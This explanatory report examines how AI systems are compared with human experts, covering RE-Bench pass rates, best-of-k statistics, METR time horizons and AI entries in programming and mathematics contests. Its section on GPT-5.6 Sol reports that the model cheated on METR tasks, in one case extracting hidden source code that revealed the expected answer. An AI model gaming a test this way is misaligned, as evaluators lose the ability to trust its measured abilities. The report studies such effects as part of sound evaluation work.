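Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page covers more models, using run logs that METR published. It records whether attempts passed or failed, rather than their normalised scores. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, passed 1% of the time, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. The later GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25%, so progress was uneven. These rates can't be compared with the factors of four and two in the original study, but they show that the best models have improved greatly. Because Opus 4.6 already passes 97% of the time, pass rates could barely distinguish it from a stronger model.

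METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker where the work needed strategic judgement. In 2024, people pulled ahead of agents as the time budget grew, but this may no longer hold for optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench.

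Developers don't publish RE-Bench scores for every new model. Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash gives no new score and relies on the safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer comparisons with people also measure other things. Jaffe and Sherburn compare computing time, which makes sense when experiments are the main expense but can't be converted into RE-Bench's hours.

### The best of several attempts

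Best-of-$k$ scoring, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, can raise a system's score well above its single-attempt success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.2$ and $k=8$, this is 83%, so a chart of best-of-8 results can show an 83% success rate for a system that succeeds on only 20% of single attempts.

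Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is meaningful when somebody can recognise the success. Google DeepMind scored its cybersecurity tests this way, with between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge. This is a reasonable way to assess the danger, because an attacker needs to break into a computer only once and usually knows when they have. But comparing models still requires the same number of attempts for each. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 10% with ten attempts and 87% with 200. Google DeepMind varied the number by model and by difficulty, which makes it harder to interpret the rise from six hard challenges solved by Gemini 2.5 models to 11 of 12 for Gemini 3 Pro.

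If nobody can tell which of the eight attempts succeeded, picking one at random gives a 20% chance of a correct result, the same as a single attempt.

Most real cases fall in between, with a check that catches some errors. Suppose a test accepts every correct solution but also accepts a share $f$ of the incorrect ones, and the system submits one of the accepted solutions at random. The probability that the submission is correct is

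$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}\left(1-\left[(1-p)(1-f)\right]^k\right).$$

The first factor is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and the second is the probability that the test accepts at least one. With $p=0.2$, $k=8$ and $f=0.1$, the result is 66%. More attempts can raise it to at most 71%, because the first factor doesn't depend on $k$. For a harder task with $p=0.02$, the maximum is 17%, and most accepted solutions are wrong. Extra attempts therefore help least on hard tasks with weak tests, where a best-of-k score can also look most impressive.

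The other weak assumption is that the attempts are independent. Copies of a model have the same training and usually the same instructions and scaffold, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all eight copies misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, they amount to one attempt. Experts who trained in different places probably make more varied mistakes, though a badly written task can mislead all of them too.

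Averages over many tasks cause a similar error even if attempts at each task are independent. Consider three systems that each succeed on 20% of attempts overall:

- One has a 20% chance on every task, so it solves 83% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts.
- One has a 50% chance on two-fifths of the tasks and no chance on the rest. It solves about 40% at least once.
- One always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves any others. Its best-of-eight score is 20%.

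The 20% average alone is not enough to calculate the best-of-eight score. Putting it into the formula gives the highest score consistent with that average, so researchers should calculate the score for each task before averaging.

Attempts could also help each other if a system learned from its failures, as people constantly do within an eight-hour session. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve by trying repeatedly, and reports that they seem to struggle. If that holds for engineering tasks, a second attempt by a model may be worth much less than a second attempt by an engineer who remembers the first.

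### A cost comparison with several winners

Suppose a firm wants to make a slow program run twice as fast. An engineer takes eight hours, costs 800 dollars and succeeds 70% of the time. Each attempt by an agent takes one hour, costs 60 dollars and succeeds 20% of the time. Before using any result, the firm has someone check it, which takes an hour and costs 100 dollars. For simplicity, assume the check is always right and the agent's attempts are independent.

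| What is held equal | Engineer's success | Agent's attempts | Agent's chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 70% | 1 | 20% |
| Eight hours of total working time | 70% | 8 | 83% |
| Eight hours by the clock, with ten copies of the agent | 70% | 80 | Over 99.9% |
| 800 dollars, leaving out checks | 70% | 13 | 95% |
| 900 dollars, including checks | 70% | 5 | 67% |

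The engineer wins the first and last comparisons, and the agent wins the other three. Someone could make either side look better by accurately citing a single row.

The last row matters most to this firm, which can't use the agent's work without checking it. The agent looks unbeatable in the clock-time row only because that row leaves out up to 80 hours of checking. Someone worried about cyberattacks might care more about the clock-time row, since a successful break-in needs no separate check.

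The last row assumes a fixed budget for one program. If the firm has many such programs and will keep paying until each one works, it should compare the cost per success instead. That is 160 dollars divided by 0.2, or 800 dollars, for the agent, and 900 dollars divided by 0.7, or about 1,290 dollars, for the engineer. The agent is cheaper on this measure because each failure costs so little. This conclusion depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the agent can never solve four-fifths of the programs, further attempts at those are wasted, and the firm needs a rule for when to give up and call the engineer.

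Gemini 4 Argon's token prices will double. If the agent's price also doubled, to 120 dollars, a budget of 900 dollars would buy only four checked attempts and a 59% chance of success.

### What readers need to redo the match

Readers with different purposes need different rules for comparing AI systems with people, so a report should contain enough data for them to apply their own. A result given only as "best of 16 in 32 hours" is not enough, because readers can't work out how good one attempt usually is. The most useful thing to publish is a record of every attempt on each task, including failed and abandoned ones, with its score, starting time, running time and cost. Records for people should also include their pay and any time spent preparing.

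Researchers comparing AI systems with people have to report how many copies of the system ran at once, what tools and feedback each side had, and how the final answer was selected. If a person chose the best attempt or checked it, the cost should include that labour. Researchers should report the time and money actually used alongside the limits, because an agent may stop long before its budget runs out.

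Token counts should separate input, output and cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and charges less to reuse. At Gemini 4 Argon's introductory prices, ten million input tokens cost 20 dollars, or 1 dollar if all are cached. Agents reread much of the same text at every step, so a cost calculated from a single token total could be badly wrong. The report should state the prices it used and their date, and separately list the cost of computers for running experiments.

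With these records, a reader can estimate the best-of-k result for any $k$ up to the number of attempts. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ all failed. Two successes in ten attempts give a best-of-five estimate of 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the earlier formula would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average when $n$ is small.

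Even complete records don't always let researchers match conditions. They can use 24 two-hour attempts to measure what a system achieves with one attempt or with 16, but not what it would achieve in eight uninterrupted hours. To make claims about longer work, they have to run longer attempts with both the system and the people.

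## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate. If a model's 50% time horizon is two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish such a task in ten minutes, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work unattended.

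Most benchmarks stop being informative once every new model scores close to 100%. Measuring difficulty in hours of human work can cover a much wider range. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and applied it to models ranging from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

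Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven were the eight-hour problems in RE-Bench. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it.

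The researchers timed skilled people on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For tasks without a successful attempt, a researcher estimated the length.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a continuous score, so the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

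Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of a task's length, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two, multiplies the odds of failure by $2^\beta$.

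To find the horizon for any other success rate, solve for the task length:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the expression in brackets is one quarter.

Like any average success rate, a time horizon doesn't show how consistent a model is from one run to the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

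### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the slope:

$$27 = 289\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585$$

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. For a one-hour task, the curve gives

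$$p = \frac{1}{1+(60/289)^{0.585}} \approx 0.71.$$

So the model should succeed on about 71% of attempts at one-hour tasks. Using the curve for this estimate is reasonable because one hour lies between the two known points. The same formula puts the 99% time horizon at $289 \times (1/99)^{1/0.585}$ minutes, or roughly seven seconds. Taken literally, this means that Opus 4.5 would succeed less than 99% of the time on any task that takes a person longer than seven seconds.

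That figure results almost entirely from the slope. In the original paper, 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% time horizons, while for Opus 4.5 the 80% time horizon was nearly eleven times shorter. If it had been five times shorter, the same 50% time horizon would have implied a 99% time horizon of 84 seconds. The slopes of individual models are also poorly measured. When METR (2026) compared ways of fitting the data, a single slope shared by all models gave the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit.

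According to a post by one of the original paper's main authors (METR, 2026), a benchmark would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% time horizon properly, and far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If a broken scorer made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

The curve is no more reliable at low success rates. Because it is symmetric on a logarithmic time scale, the ratio of the 20% time horizon to the 50% one must equal the ratio of the 50% one to the 80% one. This puts the 20% time horizon for Opus 4.5 at about 52 hours, although no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours.

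Even the 50% time horizon is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The new estimate for the same model was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. A small gap between two models' horizons is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

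### Whose working time

METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR had timed those engineers instead, it would have recorded a shorter time for every task, and every time horizon would be shorter too.

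How long a coding task takes probably depends more on familiarity with the code than on talent. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 4 hours 49 minutes would take a maintainer 16 to 58 minutes. This conversion is rough because the test covered only a small set of issues at one organisation. Still, an employer who wants to compare an agent with its own staff needs to know how long the staff would take. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

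METR also calculated task lengths only from successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the mean for all three is at least 3.6. METR argues that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but agrees that including failed attempts would make the estimated task lengths longer. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

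Measurements of the strongest models depend most on long tasks, which have the least reliable human times. In January 2026, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The other 26 had estimates. Using tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR later found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. For a task estimated at 12 hours, that range is three to 48 hours.

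These errors inflate the time horizons of the best models, because the longest estimates in a noisy list of task times are likely to be too long. METR's simulations suggested that correcting for this would lower the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR considers that result very uncertain. A simpler check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

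### Doubling times

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the original paper, the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR trusts this trend more than any single horizon, with good reason. If every task took twice as long as listed, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Consistent with this, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

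The choice of tasks has a larger effect, as METR found when it enlarged the suite.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its earlier values for the oldest models. The other rows show faster progress on the new suite, mainly because its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 are 35% and 57% lower and its estimate for GPT-5 is 55% higher. Progress has been faster since 2024 on both suites, but the exact rate depends on the suite and the starting year, so both should be reported with it.

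A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may also not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30. A model can therefore go from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

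This could explain some of the apparent acceleration, because the best models at the start of 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes. It can't explain all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly past the flat stretch. They went from an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every 100 days.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

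The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model starts to fail more often than it succeeds, so a suite can locate it only if it contains enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6, at 11 hours 59 minutes, was already close to the limit of what the suite could measure. When METR changed the model's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only turned failures into successes. The original curve was too shallow because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% time horizon, to over two hours.

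A few tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the shape of the curve does. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from its high scores on RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model may just be unusually good at optimisation problems.

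In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty for steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figures for Opus 4.5 and the doubling times in the table predate this correction.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it could report only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours on its task suite were unreliable. The suite therefore can't rank two models whose horizons both exceed 16 hours, even if one is much longer than the other.

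### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A month later, METR (2026) ran into another problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends greatly on how METR treats such attempts.

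| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment has a flaw. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that could have shown where the model starts to fail. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

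METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. A headline that quotes only "11 hours" or "270 hours" omits METR's own assessment.

### Choice of tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems. With so few tasks, the curve can also fit badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its estimated 50% time horizon was only 59 minutes because, according to the post,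 it failed every task between two and four hours.

METR agrees that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, but says that its published intervals already include this and that a lucky or unlucky choice shifts all models in the same direction. Such a shared shift would not distort the trend, but companies could still distort it by training on the kinds of tasks in the suite. It is somewhat reassuring that most models' 50% time horizons changed by only 5% to 10% when METR excluded public tasks.

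A horizon also applies only to the kind of work that was tested. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats a horizon as meaningless for a kind of work if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. An apparent case is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should roughly follow working time, and METR does not know why it failed to predict success there.

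### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and an automatic scorer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that results on such tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and cites figures that OpenAI collected on its own staff's work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

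Fitting METR's curve to those two figures, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range, gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours, far below the lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. Its researchers also know their own code much better than METR's contractors knew the code they worked on, so the same tasks would take the contractors longer.

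Naam also argues that real-world horizons grow much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. OpenAI's figures give less support to this. In March, its agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, which implies a horizon of about 50 minutes. If the horizon grew from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, it doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's own doubling times. However, Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate and starts in June. Two success rates per month are also too few to settle the question.

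In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but success rates rose at a similar pace on both. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results. It was published in November, two months after METR (2026) had assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with only five tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement.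 When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### The 50% bar

METR bases its time horizon on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept, because it can measure that rate well. It never claimed that people could hand over every task shorter than the horizon. It notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automating it is worthwhile, especially where errors are serious and hard to spot. In the original paper, the 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the trend.

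The choice of success rate matters to anyone deciding what to delegate. On the original suite, Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate and less than half an hour at 80%. A programmer who can check a result in a minute may do well to use the 50% figure, since a failed attempt wastes little time. Someone who would need a day to find an error is better served by the 80% figure, but can still expect one attempt in five to fail on tasks of that length.

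## Entering AI systems in live contests

METR chooses its own tasks, pays the people it times and decides what counts as a success. In a live contest, the organisers write new problems, keep them secret until the start, give everyone the same deadline, and score the results with their own judges or programs. They usually have no AI system of their own to promote. The contestants are well prepared, and the researchers don't have to pay them. A live contest can therefore combine a strong human baseline with a prospective evaluation, which is a test held before its problems or answers are public.

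Organisers wrote contest rules for people, so the rules leave much about AI systems unspecified. A ban on phones and internet access stops a student from getting help, but it doesn't limit how many copies of a model work on a problem or how many chips they use. If a company runs its system in its own data centre, the organisers can't see whether an engineer helps when the system gets stuck. A company whose system does badly may never announce that it entered, while human contestants' scores appear on a public scoreboard.

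### AtCoder's finals in 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, brings some of the world's best competitors to Tokyo each year for its World Tour Finals. The finals have two divisions. In the algorithm division, competitors write programs that must find exact answers within a time limit. The heuristic division has one optimisation problem with no known best solution, and whoever writes the highest-scoring program wins.

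AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) did not penalize resubmitting, but contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. The wait matters more for an AI system than for a person, because a system that can write hundreds of programs in five minutes still gets at most 12 scores an hour from the contest's scorer. It can, however, test the other programs on inputs it makes up itself. The ranking during the contest was provisional. AtCoder ran each contestant's last valid submission on new inputs afterwards, so nobody could win by fitting a program to the inputs used for the provisional scores. AtCoder accepted no submissions from 22:00 to 08:00, but that alone would not stop a system from working while the finalists slept.

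OpenAI entered a system in the heuristic division in 2025 and sponsored the event. The system ran for ten hours without human help under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of that time, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end and won. Press reports put his margin at about 9.5%. That figure depends on how that one problem awarded points, so it doesn't measure how much better he was at optimisation and can't be compared with margins on other problems.

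A year later, OpenAI sponsored the finals again and its system won both divisions. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to help humans, but the system still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed this was hard to predict.

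In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two, C and E, that none of the 12 finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points and the best human 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system solved A, B and C in under an hour. It then made several failed attempts at D and E, solving D after about three hours and E later. Problems that are hard for people are evidently not always hard for the system, since it solved C quickly but spent hours on D, which at least one finalist solved.

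Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the contest that problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. On earlier contests, the system had typically solved everything within an hour. The live contest revealed a limit that the company's tests on old problems had not. Minaiev described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, run without internet access in a small scaffold that increases the computing it uses. The Decoder's account includes no figure from him for that computing, so an employer can't use the result to estimate what similar work would cost.

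OpenAI sponsored the contest, but AtCoder chose a problem meant to help humans, which suggests that it didn't favour OpenAI's system. However, companies can choose which contests to enter. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm division in 2025, so that year's results include a second place in one division and no AI score in the other. A trend based only on published placings will leave out the weak results that companies avoided by not entering.

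### ALE-Agent's first win

Between those two finals, ALE-Agent, an AI agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI, won one of AtCoder's regular contests. It finished ahead of 804 human participants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 on 14 December 2025. The agent had the same four hours as everyone else, and made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or about 20 calls a minute. This cost about 1,300 dollars, including servers. A programmer paid 100 dollars an hour would have cost 400 dollars for the four hours, although very few programmers could have matched the result.

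The problem was to plan production in a factory where some machines make apples and other machines make those machines. The organisers expected contestants to compare many overall investment plans first and then refine the promising ones. ALE-Agent instead built a plan step by step, giving value to machines that were not yet running, and then improved it with simulated annealing. This method makes random changes to a solution and sometimes keeps a change that makes it worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck too early. Many contest programs use annealing with small changes, but the agent also rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, which seems to have given it the advantage.

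Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had thought it would be hard for language models because a good solution seemed to require insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he concluded that this insight was missing. He thought people were still better at making the initial plan, and that the agent had made up for its weaker plan with an overwhelming number of trials. His explanation suggests that the agent would struggle more when each trial is slow or expensive, as in most laboratory work, but one contest isn't enough to test this.

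ALE-Agent had entered AtCoder's contests repeatedly, with special permission, and this was its first win. Its overall record corresponds to a rating of 2592, or 66th place among active users. Entering repeatedly is like best-of-k scoring, with each contest as one attempt. An entrant with a 5% chance of winning each contest has a 64% chance of winning at least one of 20 contests. Sakana AI was right to publish the agent's full record, because the 66th-place ranking is a much better guide to the agent's next result than a single win.

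### Who watches the run: the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2025, its organisers invited AI companies to take part while the students were competing. The minutes of its international committee describe two kinds of entry (IOI, 2025). Staff checked on-site entries, for example to make sure that they had no internet access, while online entries relied on the honour system. Both groups had to keep to the students' limits on time and submissions, but companies that took part online had to state that nobody had supervised their runs or verified that they had no human help.

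The committee also wanted to keep AI results from taking publicity away from the students. Companies had to wait a week after the closing ceremony to publish their results, get the IOI's approval first, and leave other AI companies out of their announcements. This made the results harder to interpret, because the conditions didn't require companies to publish bad results and an announcement couldn't reveal how many companies had tried.

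The IOI's own records differ on the number of AI entrants. The committee's minutes mention one company on site and two online, while IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) list one on site and four elsewhere. If there were five, each with an independent 30% chance of a gold-medal score, the chance that at least one could announce gold would be 83%. A reader who saw only that announcement would probably overestimate how reliable AI systems are.

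AI companies also paid the IOI. The treasurer told the committee that the amounts were substantial but private, and OpenAI was a new sponsor of the olympiad that year. National delegations complained repeatedly about the lack of transparency, but a solid majority said in an informal poll that they were "mostly okay" with going ahead. A company that wants certification and an olympiad that needs sponsors both benefit from a good result, which is a reason to publish the terms of their arrangement.

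OpenAI's system scored at gold-medal level in 2025. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher said that only five of the 330 human participants did better. In 2024, an OpenAI system placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal.

### NVIDIA's run at IOI 2026

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an AI system in a recent contest. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, ran a system on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold-medal threshold of 361.12 and the best student's score of 498.27. To the team's knowledge, no AI system had previously outscored the best human contestant on an IOI problem set.

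The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. The team reports that it kept to the students' limits: two five-hour sessions with three problems each, no internet access, and up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. An IOI problem consists of subtasks of varying difficulty, so a program that solves only some of them still earns points.

The team's general method, GenCorrect, works in up to five rounds:

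1. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs for a problem.
2. The system compiles them, groups similar ones together, and picks ten that differ from one another.
3. It submits those ten and receives a score for each subtask.
4. The model sees these scores and some of the earlier programs before it writes the next 200.

Five rounds of ten use all 50 submissions the rules allow. For the live run, the team raised the last round to 1,000 candidates, bringing the total to as many as 1,800 per problem and 10,800 for the whole contest. The model wrote programs to generate test inputs, and the system ran every candidate on 100 of those inputs. It then used a scoring script, also written by the model, to choose the final ten.

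Students are also allowed 50 submissions per problem, but to use them all on three problems in five hours, a student would have to submit a program every two minutes. In practice, the limit constrains only the AI system, which can avoid much of that constraint by using its selection step to discard at least 95% of its programs before submission.

The team accepted a weaker model to get more candidate programs. It stored the model's numbers at lower precision and made other changes for speed, which let the model write 3.7 times faster but lowered the average score of a single program on the IOI 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. At 52.8%, one program per problem would have earned about 317 points, and gold required 438.3. The medal therefore depended on the whole system, including the selection of candidates and the feedback from the scorer, so a programmer who asks the same model for one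 solution should expect much weaker results.

The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once. Running all of them through both sessions would have taken 7,600 chip-hours and cost $38,000 at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour. Ficek and colleagues state that the comparison used the same time and submission limits, but not equal resources.

After the contest, they also ran the general method five times on the same problems. Such repeat runs are rare in contest claims. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with a mean of 521.72. Even the lowest cleared the gold threshold by more than 130 points, so the system's lead over that threshold is secure. The system would probably beat the best student, who scored 498.27, on any one run, but at least one of the five runs fell short.

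The live score was about 14 points above the mean of the repeats. The team considers this consistent with the benefit it expected from its changes, but the repeats varied by 50 points, so one live run can't show that the changes helped.

### Twelve out of twelve at the ICPC

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students in teams of three. At the 2025 World Finals, each team had five hours and one computer to work on 12 problems. A program counted only if it passed every hidden test. The judges ranked teams by the number of problems solved and broke ties by adding up the times at which each team's solutions were accepted, plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong attempt.

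OpenAI's system solved all 12 ICPC problems and would have come first, according to The Decoder. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. If the ninth was correct, the eight failures would have added 160 minutes to the system's time. This would not have changed its rank, because it solved more problems than any human team. The ICPC's penalty discourages guessing among teams of similar strength, but it has little effect on an entrant that can eventually solve every problem.

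Sharing one computer also has no clear equivalent for AI. It forces three teammates to plan on paper and take turns typing, which is part of the skill the contest tests. OpenAI's entry was a group of models, so GPT-5 alone did not achieve its score of 12 out of 12.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold level at the same contest. The top four teams receive gold medals, and Ficek and colleagues note that the fourth-placed team solved nine problems. "Gold level" at the ICPC could therefore mean solving anywhere from nine to 12 problems, so a report should give the number solved.

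### Who grades the proofs at the mathematics olympiad

A program can score the programming contests, but the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires written proofs that someone has to read. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. A complete proof earns seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a system had solved the same five IMO problems, for 35 points. Google DeepMind had entered officially, and IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score, but add that the review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model. The IMO therefore could not confirm how Google DeepMind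 had produced the proofs. The company had also given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on IMO problems, which a student would have to memorise before the exam.

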